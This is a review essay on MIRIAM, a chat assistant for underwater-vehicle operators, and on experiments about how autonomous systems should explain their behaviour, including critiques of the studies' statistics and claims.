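MIRIAM properly answered 86.4% of queries when misspelled and out-of-domain queries were excluded. Including the misspelled queries lowers the figure to 84.0%, and including both lowers it to 78.8%. The last figure is closest to what an operator would experience, because operators misspell words and cannot know in advance which topics the system covers. Queries within the domain failed because the parser's rules did not cover their wording.

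One participant said it was hard to rephrase a question after thinking of the first wording. Another asked what a general electric fault was, but MIRIAM could only report the fault, not define it. Robb and colleagues later added definitions. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues added answers to "why" and "why not" questions, which they derived from an expert's account of the vehicle's behaviour.

Five participants praised the alerts and updates, while two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of the two suspected that this was because the mission had been sped up, which is plausible, since updates that would normally come eight minutes apart came every minute. Another participant noticed that MIRIAM left out the spiral down to survey altitude. Participants also asked for alarm sounds and for links between the chat and the map.

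Eight participants liked how easily or quickly they could get information. One said that MIRIAM gave access to facts that only an expert could otherwise find in SeeTrack, and another saw it as a way for operators to confirm what they were seeing on the map. In a real mission, confirming the map might be as useful as getting facts without an expert, but the chat and map both draw on Neptune's data, so comparing them won't reveal errors in those data.

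### Did chat raise awareness?

Nobody in the study used SeeTrack without MIRIAM, so the study did not measure how participants would have scored with the map alone. Heavier chat use could also be correlated with higher scores for several reasons without causing them.

MIRIAM answered between 58% and 100% of queries, depending on the person. Someone whose phrasing happened to suit the parser would have had more reason to keep using chat and would have got more correct answers from it. That pattern would reflect how well the parser worked for them, and would be little evidence of whether chat is better than a map. The questions may also have favoured chat. A user could type "What is the total mission progress?" into MIRIAM almost word for word, whereas a question about the vehicle's distance from an exclusion zone would suit the map.

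It is also unclear how well the score measures awareness. Endsley's technique of pausing a task is meant to capture what a person knows at that moment. Robb and colleagues do not say they hid the screen during the pauses, and they describe participants extracting information when asked for it. If participants could look up answers during a pause, a high score shows that they could find a fact quickly. That is useful to an operator, but an operator who has to ask about a fault may not have noticed it.

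The test was easier than working at sea because the database contained every event and status update from the simulated mission. However, the simulation ran at eight times normal speed, which made the test harder because two minutes of the mission passed during 15 seconds of typing. Robb and colleagues also acknowledge that the novelty of chat may have affected the results, and they planned longer studies to check. Two of the six authors and all the participants worked for SeeByte.

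Later papers often describe the result as if the study had compared the two interfaces. The original paper is partly responsible, because it calls the study observational but lists among its contributions evidence that adding a conversational agent can improve awareness over graphics alone. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues wrote later that year that the combination had been shown to increase awareness compared with the graphical interface. In their account of the sea-loch trial, Robb and colleagues wrote in one place that chat had improved awareness and in another that it was "associated with" better awareness; only the second wording is accurate. By 2019 the claim had become a premise for new work. *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (Hastie, Robb and colleagues, 2019) is an example. The trade outlet Offshore Technology went further, reporting that trials with real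 AUVs in Loch Linnhe had increased both awareness and trust. These appear to be the sea-loch trials, which did not measure awareness or trust.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign operators to the map alone or the map with chat, show them the same missions, hide both displays during the pauses, and compare scores. The nearest result comes from ships. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that a voice system that prompted novice navigators about their situation improved their awareness and decisions in a simulator. That is some reason to expect MIRIAM's alerts to help, but it is weaker evidence that typed questions would help, or that experts who already know the map well would benefit.

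### Later conversational agents

The Heriot-Watt group next looked at what such an agent should say. *Exploring Interaction with Remote Autonomous Systems* (2019) was an in-depth qualitative study in which twelve marine scientists and engineers used a prototype agent. The researchers used the participants' reactions to derive nine design recommendations for the content and style of the agent's language. This kind of study can identify what likely users want that SeeByte's own developers might not have guessed, but it was not designed to measure whether the agent improves users' awareness.

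Other studies replaced the parser with a person. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, participants believe they are talking to a machine while a hidden researcher chooses the replies. *Corpus of Multimodal Interaction for Collaborative Planning* (Katsakioris, Laskov and colleagues, 2019) used two such wizards to simulate VERSO, an assistant for planning AUV missions. One wizard chatted with the operator while the other built the plan in SeeTrack and supplied pictures of it. In the 22 resulting conversations, operators relied heavily on the map even when they planned by chat. About 16% of all dialogue acts concerned images, and participants rated the usefulness of the pictures at 4.6 out of 5. Words alone were often too vague. For example, placing a target "near survey3" doesn't specify its position when the survey area may be a mile wide.

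An expert rated 45% of the plans for the first, harder mission as high quality and another 45% as low or very low. More experienced operators tended to produce better plans for that mission, so the assistant did not make up for a lack of expertise, although one of the project's aims was to reduce training time. Replies took about 15 seconds on average, and participants found the system slow.

Lopes, Robb and colleagues used a single wizard and a more urgent task in *Towards a Conversational Agent for Remote Robot-Human Teaming*. Twenty-five students had three minutes to put out a fire on a simulated oil rig by directing ground robots and drones through a talking assistant. The wizard mostly picked prepared sentences, which the software filled in with current data, and typed only 2% of the replies. Together with MIRIAM's failures, this suggests that templates can cover most of what an agent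 needs to say in a narrow task, and that understanding what people ask is harder. Later researchers have used language models for that understanding.

Hastie and colleagues used the same set-up to test whether people trust an assistant more when it takes charge. Participants tried two versions, choosing the robots themselves in one and approving the assistant's suggestions in the other. Trust did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers then split participants by which version came first and found a difference on one item of a 14-item questionnaire. Those who began by approving suggestions expected the assistant to make errors 10% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. If the researchers tested all 14 items separately and the items were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about half the time, so the result only weakly supports their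 conclusion that handing over control at first leads to higher trust.

The assistant on the rig spoke through a robot head with a projected face. *Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) compared that head with an ordinary smart speaker. Both used the same voice, and each participant tried both. People looked at the head for longer and performed better with it, and there were signs that they trusted it more, though a minority found the face unsettling or distracting. Longer looks at a robot's face may not be an advantage for an AUV operator who has a chart to watch.

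Meanwhile, MIRIAM moved beyond AUVs. Offshore Technology describes a version for oil and gas sites, developed with the energy company Total, that accepts spoken or typed commands as well as questions and works with a digital replica of the site. Parsing errors are more serious with commands, because a misread command can send a robot to the wrong place rather than just produce a wrong answer. *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* gives a reason not to rely on the obvious safeguard of asking users to confirm each interpretation. Participants typed reports to an agent and then accepted or rejected its interpretations. The agent was right 92% of the time, and some participants accepted wrong interpretations, probably because they had got used to its being right.

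## Answering why and why not from an expert's account

MIRIAM's database can show that a vehicle is climbing, but not why. To supply the reasons, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked an expert to watch videos of missions in SeeTrack and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud. They turned this commentary into a tree of possible reasons, which MIRIAM checks against the mission data when an operator asks a question. They call this the speak-aloud method.

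The tree is used to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which answers to both improved people's understanding of a system, but only answers to "why?" increased their trust.

### From commentary to tree

The tree in *Explainable Autonomy through Natural Language* (Chiyah Garcia, 2019) starts from an event as the operator sees it, which in the published branch is a vehicle spiralling up. The next level lists the expert's reasons, such as a GPS fix, and the level below that gives a more detailed version of each. The detailed version of the GPS reason adds that the vehicle is taking the fix at the start of Survey0 to improve the quality of its data.

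Someone has to convert the expert's remarks into conditions that software can test. Suppose the expert says, "It's coming up because it gets a fix before it starts a survey." The software needs a rule such as "the next objective is a survey, and the vehicle is within 50 metres of it". The expert didn't give a distance, so whoever writes the rule has to ask for one or guess. Neither of the 2018 papers on the method describes this step or gives the number of missions the expert watched.

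When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, the software finds the branch for that event and compares the reasons in it with the mission's current status and history. The software should discard a reason that doesn't fit, such as a GPS fix on a leg where the plan forbids fixes. Each remaining reason gets a confidence value, and a template puts the reason into a sentence with a label of "high confidence" (above 80%), "medium" (40% to 80%) or "low" (below 40%). The researchers consulted the expert when setting these boundaries.

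### Why is the vehicle spiralling up?

In the sample conversation in *Explain Yourself*, the vehicle first spirals down. MIRIAM gives one reason with high confidence: the vehicle is descending to the 16-metre depth of Survey0. When the vehicle later spirals up and the operator asks why, MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be doing a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth of five metres.

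Both reasons fit the depth readings so far, so the operator waits, then asks MIRIAM to confirm the reason. MIRIAM now gives a GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence. *Explainable Autonomy* includes a version of the conversation in which MIRIAM reports, between the two questions, that the vehicle has reached Survey0. This may explain the change, because if the vehicle takes fixes at the start of surveys, its arrival there makes a fix more likely.

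In *Explain Yourself*, the operator then asks why the vehicle is doing a GPS fix. MIRIAM replies, with medium confidence, that the fix will improve the survey data. The action and its purpose therefore have separate confidence labels. *Explainable Autonomy* puts both into one sentence and labels the whole sentence "high confidence", which can be too high. Suppose the vehicle is 90% likely to be doing a fix and, if it is, the stated purpose is 60% likely to be right (both figures are invented). The combined sentence is then 54% likely to be true and should be labelled only medium.

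### How one message can change a label

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update probabilities when new data arrive:

new probability of a reason = (old probability × chance of the message if that reason is true) / (the sum of this product over all the reasons)

Here is how the rule would work for the report that the vehicle has reached Survey0, using invented numbers:

| | GPS fix | Move to safe depth |
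|---|---|---|
| Probability before the message | 50% (medium) | 50% (medium) |
| Chance of this message at this point in the climb | 60% | 10% |
| Product of the two | 30% | 5% |
| Probability after the message | 86% (high) | 14% (low) |

One message has changed the label on both reasons. If the two reasons start out equally likely, a message raises one of them above 80% only if it is more than four times as likely under that reason as under the other. If the acoustic link loses the message, both reasons stay at medium.

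MIRIAM may not work this way. *Explain Yourself* calls the value a probability, while *Explainable Autonomy* calls it a confidence value based on the information available at that point in the mission. The papers give the boundaries between labels and explain that when MIRIAM shows only one reason, it breaks ties using an order recommended by the expert. They do not explain where the starting values come from, how much each piece of data changes them, or whether the values for competing reasons add up to 100%. If they do, at most two competing reasons can be labelled medium at once, and four equally likely reasons would all be labelled low. If they don't, two incompatible reasons could both be labelled high, and the operator could not treat the label as a probability.

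Neither paper reports a check of the labels' accuracy, although MIRIAM's developers had a simulator they could have used for one. According to Robb and colleagues, it runs Neptune on one or two virtual AUVs and can introduce faults or drain the battery faster. The developers could have asked questions at random moments and compared the answers with the behaviour Neptune had selected. Fourteen correct high-confidence answers in a row, each from a separate mission, would be good evidence of accuracy, because a system that was right only 80% of the time would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

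The wording of the labels is also unsettled. Weather forecasters use phrases such as "it is likely", but informal feedback from MIRIAM's users indicated that such phrases might reduce confidence in the system. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues concluded that these phrases may not suit critical situations. But an operator deciding whether to abort should have less confidence in an answer that is uncertain.

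### Why has the vehicle not taken a GPS fix?

In a second sample conversation, the vehicle is in transit to Point0, with an estimated 15 minutes to go. The operator sees in SeeTrack that the vehicle has not taken a GPS fix for some time and asks why not. MIRIAM answers, with high confidence, that the vehicle is not allowed to take GPS fixes during this transit.

With invented conditions and data, the software's search for what blocked the fix might look like this:

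| Condition for a fix | Mission data | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan allows fixes on this leg | Not during the transit to Point0 | No |
| The last fix was over 30 minutes ago | 42 minutes ago | Yes |
| The GPS receiver is working | No recent report | Unknown |

The first condition is enough to explain why there was no fix. High confidence is also reasonable if the restriction is part of the mission plan, because the operator's computer already has the plan and can check it without an acoustic message. But an operator who wants the vehicle to take a fix also needs to know about the other conditions, because lifting the restriction won't help if the receiver has failed.

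"Why is the vehicle not doing Target0?" is a harder question. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used it in their experiment on how much detail to give, but their paper does not include MIRIAM's answer. The vehicle may not have reached that objective yet, or Neptune may have given it to another vehicle. The database can show which happened if it records each objective's progress and assigned vehicle. If Neptune reassigned the objective, the operator may well ask why the other vehicle was a better choice. An expert can explain that currents affect how Neptune assigns objectives, but watching a video would not show whether a particular current changed the decision.

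### What the expert can miss

The speak-aloud method doesn't need access to the autonomy software's code, a considerable advantage when the product is commercial. It also produces answers in operators' own vocabulary. Because their expert came from the same group as the operators, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the explanations to fit operators' mental models and help with training. They contrast this with household robots, whose users and planning experts think about the robot in very different ways.

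Experts and operators drawn from the same group may share a mistaken belief about Neptune. The tree will then contain the mistake, and operators will have no reason to question it. The expert also worked from recordings of the SeeTrack display, so causes that look identical there are hard to tell apart, and the expert may not think to mention a cause that never arose in the recorded missions.

A missing cause can matter even when it is unlikely. Suppose that a climbing vehicle has a 4% chance of having a fault that forces it to the surface, and that the two ordinary reasons are equally likely. A depth reading of two metres then arrives. Suppose this reading is 20 times as likely under a GPS fix or a fault as under a move to the safe depth of five metres. All these numbers are invented:

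| Reason | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPS fix | 48% | 88% |
| Move to safe depth | 48% | 4% |
| Fault | 4% | 7% |

The high-confidence label on the GPS fix is now justified, but the fault has also become more likely. If a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a needless abort, aborting is the better choice once the fault's probability passes about 5%, which it now has. If the tree has no branch for the fault, the same calculation gives the GPS fix 95%, and the operator sees only a reassuring answer. To avoid this, the tree needs branches for rare but serious causes, and MIRIAM should show them even when confidence in them is low.

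No expert can list every cause in advance. In an abstract for the seminar report edited by Greenyer and colleagues, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and Hastie write that autonomous systems have changing goals that people cannot always know and program ahead of time. Changing goals can also leave a fixed list of reasons incomplete.

The tree also goes out of date. The method works with any autonomy software, but each tree describes only one version, and companies continually add behaviours and states. Gavriilidis and colleagues warn that keeping an explainer current takes considerable time and effort. If an update made vehicles surface to send data, MIRIAM would still use the old tree and attribute the climb to a GPS fix or a move to the safe depth, and nothing would alert the operator to the error.

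Gavriilidis and colleagues derived a newer tree from an in-depth interview with a SeeByte expert and used it to choose which vehicle states to record. When they trained a model on those states, the model confused some behaviours with others, probably because an internal state was missing. An expert's account can therefore leave out something that the software uses.

The 2018 papers suggest that the method could also describe complex deep-learning systems. A year later, Chiyah Garcia listed the method's possible difficulties, including the manual work, the problem of scaling it up, and machine-learning systems, which an expert may find hard to explain. An expert can infer a rule such as "get a fix before each survey" from a few missions, but a neural network may not follow any rule that simple.

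### Explanation or rationalisation?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason is the one that produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

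Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call their expert's account a rationalisation, and compare it to the work of Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues in *Rationalization* (2017). Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played the video game *Frogger*, then used the remarks to build a neural network that generated similar ones for a program playing the game. The generated remarks described the situation as a human player might, and did not have to reflect how the program chose its moves. Even so, 53 online participants found them more satisfying than plain statements of each action or a display of numbers. People's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it reflects how a system made its decision.

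The AUV expert's account is more likely to be faithful than the *Frogger* players' explanations. The players were explaining their own moves, whereas the expert was explaining the vehicle's behaviour, and MIRIAM checks the expert's reasons against mission data before showing them. But some parts of MIRIAM's answers are probably more faithful than others. "The vehicle is not allowed to do GPS fixes" describes a restriction that Neptune presumably checks, while "To improve the quality of the data" describes a purpose that people had in mind. Neptune may just have a rule to take a fix at the start of each survey, with no representation of data quality. An operator who took the purpose literally might expect an extra fix whenever the data got worse.

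Chiyah Garcia and colleagues argue that a separate model of the vehicle's behaviour helps when communications are limited and unreliable, because MIRIAM can build up information from whatever data arrive. They also see the model's distance from the software's low-level design as an advantage, since it allows broad explanations that focus on what happens during a mission. This is a good argument for an operator who has to decide quickly whether a climb is normal, but a weaker one for an accident investigator, who needs the actual cause.

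An explainer with access to the control software can be more exact. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that generates answers from a robot's behaviour tree, the structure that controls which action it takes. The software records the state of the tree and the robot's surroundings, builds a model of what affects what, and searches for changes that would have led to a different decision. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration level is 0.8. At 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the sequence of symbols. An expert watching a video might guess that frustration mattered, but not where the threshold was. The method needs the robot's tree and information about what each part of it reads and changes, so SeeByte would have to make the equivalent information available for Neptune.

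Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already understood a model would not need an explanation of it. This objection is weaker for rule-based autonomy software than for the neural networks they had in mind. Developers who know the rules can compare them with each branch of the expert's tree. They could also use the expert's conditions to predict the vehicle's next behaviour and count how often the software makes the same choice, a check that Jacovi and Goldberg call a fidelity test.

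A wrong prediction would reveal a fault in the tree, but the tree could also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. For example, a vehicle might surface for a fix every 30 minutes, and in the recorded missions a survey might always start at those times. The expert's rule would then predict every fix until a survey started at a different time. To tell the two rules apart, developers would have to simulate missions in which the survey starts early or late.

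## How many reasons to give and in how much detail

When MIRIAM finds two possible reasons for a climb, it can show one or both, in a short or long version. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested three of these combinations in 2018 with people who work with AUVs. Three of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment on how a robot should explain a failure. The first study seems to favour short answers and the second long ones, but their findings conflict less than this suggests.

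### Soundness and completeness

The two main terms in the 2018 experiment, soundness and completeness, come from a study of music recommendations, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). The study defines soundness as how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness as how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the one the system uses, and less complete if it leaves out part of the reasoning.

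Their recommender combined the predictions of 100 decision trees to choose each song. The soundest explanation described this process and showed a sample of the trees. The least sound explanation gave a single rule about one feature, such as loudness, that roughly imitated the trees' choices. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many listeners with similar tastes they showed, and whether they included the recommender's certainty and an overview of the whole process.

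After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. None of the 17 participants had a background in computer science. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score out of ten. Explanations that were both sound and complete produced three of the four highest scores, while sound but incomplete explanations produced some of the lowest. Complete explanations with low soundness had the second-highest average score, and participants thought them most worth the effort, but the three lowest trust ratings also came from this group. One participant could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. The groups had only four or five people each, so these results are suggestive at best.

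Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. An AUV operator could similarly assume that a vehicle checks for nearby ships before it surfaces, and a list of reasons for surfacing would not correct that belief.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues use both terms more narrowly, completeness for how many of the possible reasons an answer gives and soundness for how much detail it takes from the expert's tree. By the 2013 definitions, however, leaving out detail makes an answer less complete but no less sound. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is just as true as a longer sentence that adds where and why. "The vehicle takes a fix before every survey" would be unsound if the software takes one every 30 minutes. The AUV experiment therefore tested brevity, and its results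 do not show whether operators would accept a simplification that is partly false.

### The same answer in three forms

Each participant saw answers in only one of three forms. These are the first replies to "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?", slightly shortened:

| Form | Label in the paper | MIRIAM's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, all reasons | Low soundness, high completeness | Doing a GPS fix (medium confidence), or transiting to its safe depth (medium confidence) |
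| Detailed, all reasons | High soundness, high completeness | Doing a GPS fix at the start of Survey0 to improve the data (medium confidence), or transiting to its safe depth of 5 m (medium confidence) |
| Detailed, one reason | High soundness, low completeness | Doing a GPS fix at the start of Survey0 to improve the data (medium confidence) |

The researchers did not test a single brief reason, because they thought it would leave out too much to be useful.

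The 21 participants, 18 men and 3 women, all worked in AUV software as operators, developers or engineers. Seven saw each form. The participants already felt well informed about AUVs. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.2 to the statement that they had a good understanding of how AUVs work, and 6.3 to a similar statement about what AUVs can do.

In the online experiment, all participants watched the same three videos in the same order. Each video showed a mission in SeeTrack with a chat beside it. In the first two, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling down or up, then asks again once more data have arrived. In the third, the operator asks why the vehicle is not doing Target0. Participants rated the explanations after each video and filled in a trust questionnaire once, at the end.

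| Average rating | Brief, all reasons | Detailed, all reasons | Detailed, one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how AUVs work (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| Helped me understand what the AUVs were doing (1–7) | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Average of those two ratings | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 6.06 | 5.56 | 5.51 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust (0–100%) | 72.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 |

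Brief answers that gave all the reasons scored highest on every measure except trust. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that the lead these answers had on the three understanding scores was statistically significant, but the differences in satisfaction, worth and trust were not. They recommend giving several possible reasons in few words.

The evidence for the "few words" part of this advice is stronger than for the "several reasons" part. Only the two detailed forms differ solely in the number of reasons, and the difference between them narrowly missed significance (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.0167 after correcting for three comparisons). The tests were also one-tailed, which is appropriate when researchers have predicted the direction of a difference, but the music study's results would have suggested that detailed answers with all the reasons would do best.

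There is still a good argument for giving more than one reason. In the second video, the most likely reason changes between the two questions. Participants who had seen only one reason saw MIRIAM replace it with another, while the others had seen both from the start. The researchers suggest that seeing the reason change may explain the lower trust in the one-reason group, although a difference this size could also be due to chance.

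The group given single-reason answers rated them as explaining how AUVs work increasingly well over the session, and its ratings after the last video were the highest of the three groups. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that single reasons might suit less urgent situations. But only the last video included a why-not question, so the rise could be due to that question rather than to learning.

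In the published conversation, the answer that gives "all reasons" contains only two. If a tree held eight possible reasons for a climb, the system would need a way to choose among them. One sensible test is whether a reason would change what the operator does. An operator would leave the vehicle alone whether it was climbing to get a GPS fix or to reach a safe depth, so omitting one of those reasons does little harm. A possible fault might require an abort, so the answer should include it even when it is unlikely.

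### Ratings of understanding

Participants rated whether the explanations helped them, but nobody tested what they had understood. A participant who wrongly concluded that AUVs take a GPS fix before every survey could still have given a 7. An engineer who already knew how AUVs work might have given a low rating to a clear and accurate answer because it contained nothing new. Participants also watched someone else's conversation and had no decision to make, so a long answer had little drawback for them beyond a few seconds' reading.

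In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) say that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models. The experiment cannot show this, because every participant received explanations. The questionnaires don't provide a before-and-after comparison either, because the first asked how well participants understood AUVs and the later ones asked whether the explanations helped.

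The explanations people rate as most helpful can differ from those that best help them spot errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study of five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants rated explanations that argued for the answer helpful most often (83%), but people who saw them accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw no explanation. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers (47%), although they rated the explanations helpful less often (72%). Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

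### Checking the statistics

The significance of the 2018 results is also doubtful. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores from lowest to highest and compares the groups' average ranks:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(R̄ᵢ − R̄)²

Here *N* is the total number of scores, *nᵢ* the number in a group, *R̄ᵢ* that group's average rank and *R̄* the average of all the ranks. *H* is largest when the groups do not overlap. With 21 untied scores in three groups of seven, that means ranks 1 to 7 in one group, 8 to 14 in another and 15 to 21 in the last. The average ranks are then 4, 11 and 18:

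H = 12 / (21 × 22) × 7 × (7² + 0² + 7²) = 17.82

The paper reports a value of 17.846, just above this maximum, for the average of the two understanding ratings. Tied scores can raise the maximum to 20, but a value near 18 would still mean that the groups hardly overlapped. The ratings overlapped a great deal, because the standard deviations within the groups were between 0.96 and 1.28, while the largest difference between group averages was 0.86.

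The researchers probably entered each person's ratings of the three videos as separate scores, which would give 63 scores and a maximum *H* of about 55. But the test assumes that scores are independent, and someone who tends to give high ratings will probably do so after every video.

If everyone had given the same rating all three times, entering each rating three times would have multiplied *H* by 62/20, or 3.1. Dividing the reported values by 3.1 gives 3.0 for understanding how AUVs work, 3.1 for understanding what they were doing, and 5.8 for the average of the two, all below 5.99, the usual threshold for significance with three groups. People's ratings did vary between videos, so the right correction is probably smaller, and some of the differences might still be significant. Anyone with the original data could check by averaging each person's ratings and running the test on the 21 averages.

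Brief answers that give all the reasons may well be the best of the three forms, but the experiment is better evidence of what a small group of AUV professionals liked than of what helped them understand a mission.

### Explaining a failed mission

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, tested what people understood. They analysed responses from 238 members of the public, recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated land-based inspection robot moving around a gas station. Two videos showed successful missions, to familiarise participants with the robot, and five showed failures.

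After each video, participants chose from a list what had happened and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. The researchers averaged each participant's changes in correctness and confidence over the five failures, so each person counted once. At the end, participants rated their trust in the robot.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five forms of explanation. The table gives shortened versions for a robot with a low battery, with results relative to the first form:

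| What the explanation contained | Example | Correctness | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | My goal was to move from Point A to Point B. | – | – | – |
| Failed action | I could not navigate on my planned path. | No significant change | Little change | No significant difference |
| Failed action and cause | I could not navigate a path because I was low on power. | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
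| Failed action and history | I left my start point. Then I slowed to a stop and could not continue. | No significant change | Higher | No significant difference |
| Failed action, cause and history | I left my start point. Then I slowed to a stop because I was low on power, so I could not continue. | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Giving the cause made people better at identifying the fault, which is unsurprising because they only had to match the stated cause, such as low power, to an option in the list. This is still useful evidence, since an operator also has to take in a stated cause. However, the explanations were all accurate, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a wrong one. If participants had been falsely told that the battery was low, many would probably have chosen the wrong option.

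Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations with both cause and history work best. These explanations had the highest trust score, but they scored significantly higher only than explanations with the goal alone or the failed action alone. The researchers report no significant advantage over the cause alone, for either trust or correctness. In the original wording, the explanation with the cause has 21 words, and the one that adds history has 45.

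The five forms come from an earlier experiment with a simulated kitchen robot. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked 70 online participants to identify why the robot had failed to move an object and how to fix the problem. Explanations that included the cause helped people identify failures better than explanations that named only the failed action. The evidence for including history was weaker. When the researchers grouped explanations by whether they included it, the only significant difference they reported was between explanations with history and no explanation. They set no limit on the length of explanations and left the balance between information and conciseness for later work.

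History may be more useful to an AUV operator than to these participants, who had just watched the robot slow down and stop. An operator who did not receive the vehicle's last two status reports might not know that it had finished its survey line before climbing.

### Confidence without accuracy

The most important result of the 2023 experiment is that giving people history without a cause raised their confidence significantly compared with the control group, but did not improve their accuracy and may have slightly reduced it. Robb and colleagues call this misplaced confidence and warn that it could have serious consequences in real operations.

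Most of the history repeated what the video had shown, so it gave people little reason to be more certain. A connected story may have felt like an explanation. The line "Then I slowed to a stop and could not continue" could also have suggested an obstacle to someone who had not considered a low battery. The experiment was not designed to separate these possibilities.

An AUV explainer could easily produce the same kind of answer. Suppose an operator asks why the vehicle is climbing and gets this reply: "The vehicle completed line 4 of Survey0, began its turn, and then started to climb." Even if all of that is correct, the operator can't tell whether the vehicle is climbing to get a GPS fix or because something failed. If the explainer can't determine the cause, its answer should include that: "It began climbing after line 4. The cause is unknown."

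Other studies have found similar effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's prediction. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8% but made people more confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found, in experiments with 301 participants, that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when they did not make the answers more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

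Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence in their decisions was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, whether or not they had received an explanation. Confidence also does not always indicate accuracy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to work out what goal a trained software agent was pursuing. More confident people were more accurate with one method of explanation but less accurate with another.

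To choose an explanation style, developers therefore need to ask operators questions with known answers, as Robb and colleagues did, and not only how sure they feel. They also need to include some cases in which the explanation is wrong or the cause is missing.

### Brief answers that include the cause

Short answers contained different information in the two Heriot-Watt experiments. In 2018, even the brief answer named the possible causes of the climb. The detailed version added the purpose of the fix, where it took place and the depth in metres. In 2023, the shortest explanations left out the cause. An answer that gives the cause in a few words fits both sets of results.

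The participants also differed. People who work on AUVs know why a vehicle needs GPS fixes, so they gain little from a reminder that a fix improves the data. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have been redundant or added to their participants' mental load, though they did not measure load. Robb and colleagues also acknowledge that experts might find the longer explanations too wordy.

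Research on teaching supports this idea, but only indirectly, because it concerns learning a subject rather than supervising a vehicle. *Rethinking pre-training* describes the expertise reversal effect, in which detailed guidance that helps beginners becomes redundant or distracting for people who know more. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* cites an example in which explanatory text alongside an animation helped novices, while experts did better without the text.

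An explainer can safely leave out general facts that experienced operators already know, such as what a GPS fix is for. It should still include facts about the current mission that they have no other way to learn, such as that the vehicle has 18% of its battery left. A novice might need both.

How many reasons to give, and in how much detail, also depends on the situation. The 2018 videos showed normal behaviour that an operator might misread, and the first question came before MIRIAM could determine which reason was right, so it made sense to list the possibilities. In 2023, the robot had failed and the explanation could state one definite cause. After a failure, an operator needs the cause and enough detail to decide what to do next.

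An experiment with a physical robot shows that the content of the extra words matters more than their number. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot helped one put objects on a shelf. When the robot could not carry an object and gave only the failed action and a request for help, 82% of people solved the problem. When it also gave the cause, 55% did. With the longest explanation, which added other details to the cause, 97% did.

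When the robot could not reach the right place on the shelf, 18% of people succeeded with the shortest explanation and 61% with the longest. People given the longest version also learned that the object belonged in the place the robot couldn't reach. Some of the others probably understood the failure but put the object on the wrong shelf. For an AUV, "The vehicle has stopped because it cannot enter the exclusion zone" might similarly be less useful than an answer that also identifies the zone.

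Khanna and colleagues also tried shortening the explanations as people gained experience, and concluded that performance remained comparable. On the shelf problem, however, 8 of the 11 people who still received the longest explanation succeeded in the third of four rounds, compared with 4 of 11 and 2 of 11 in the two groups that had started with it but now received the shortest. Designers of an AUV explainer should be cautious about dropping details just because the operator has seen them before.

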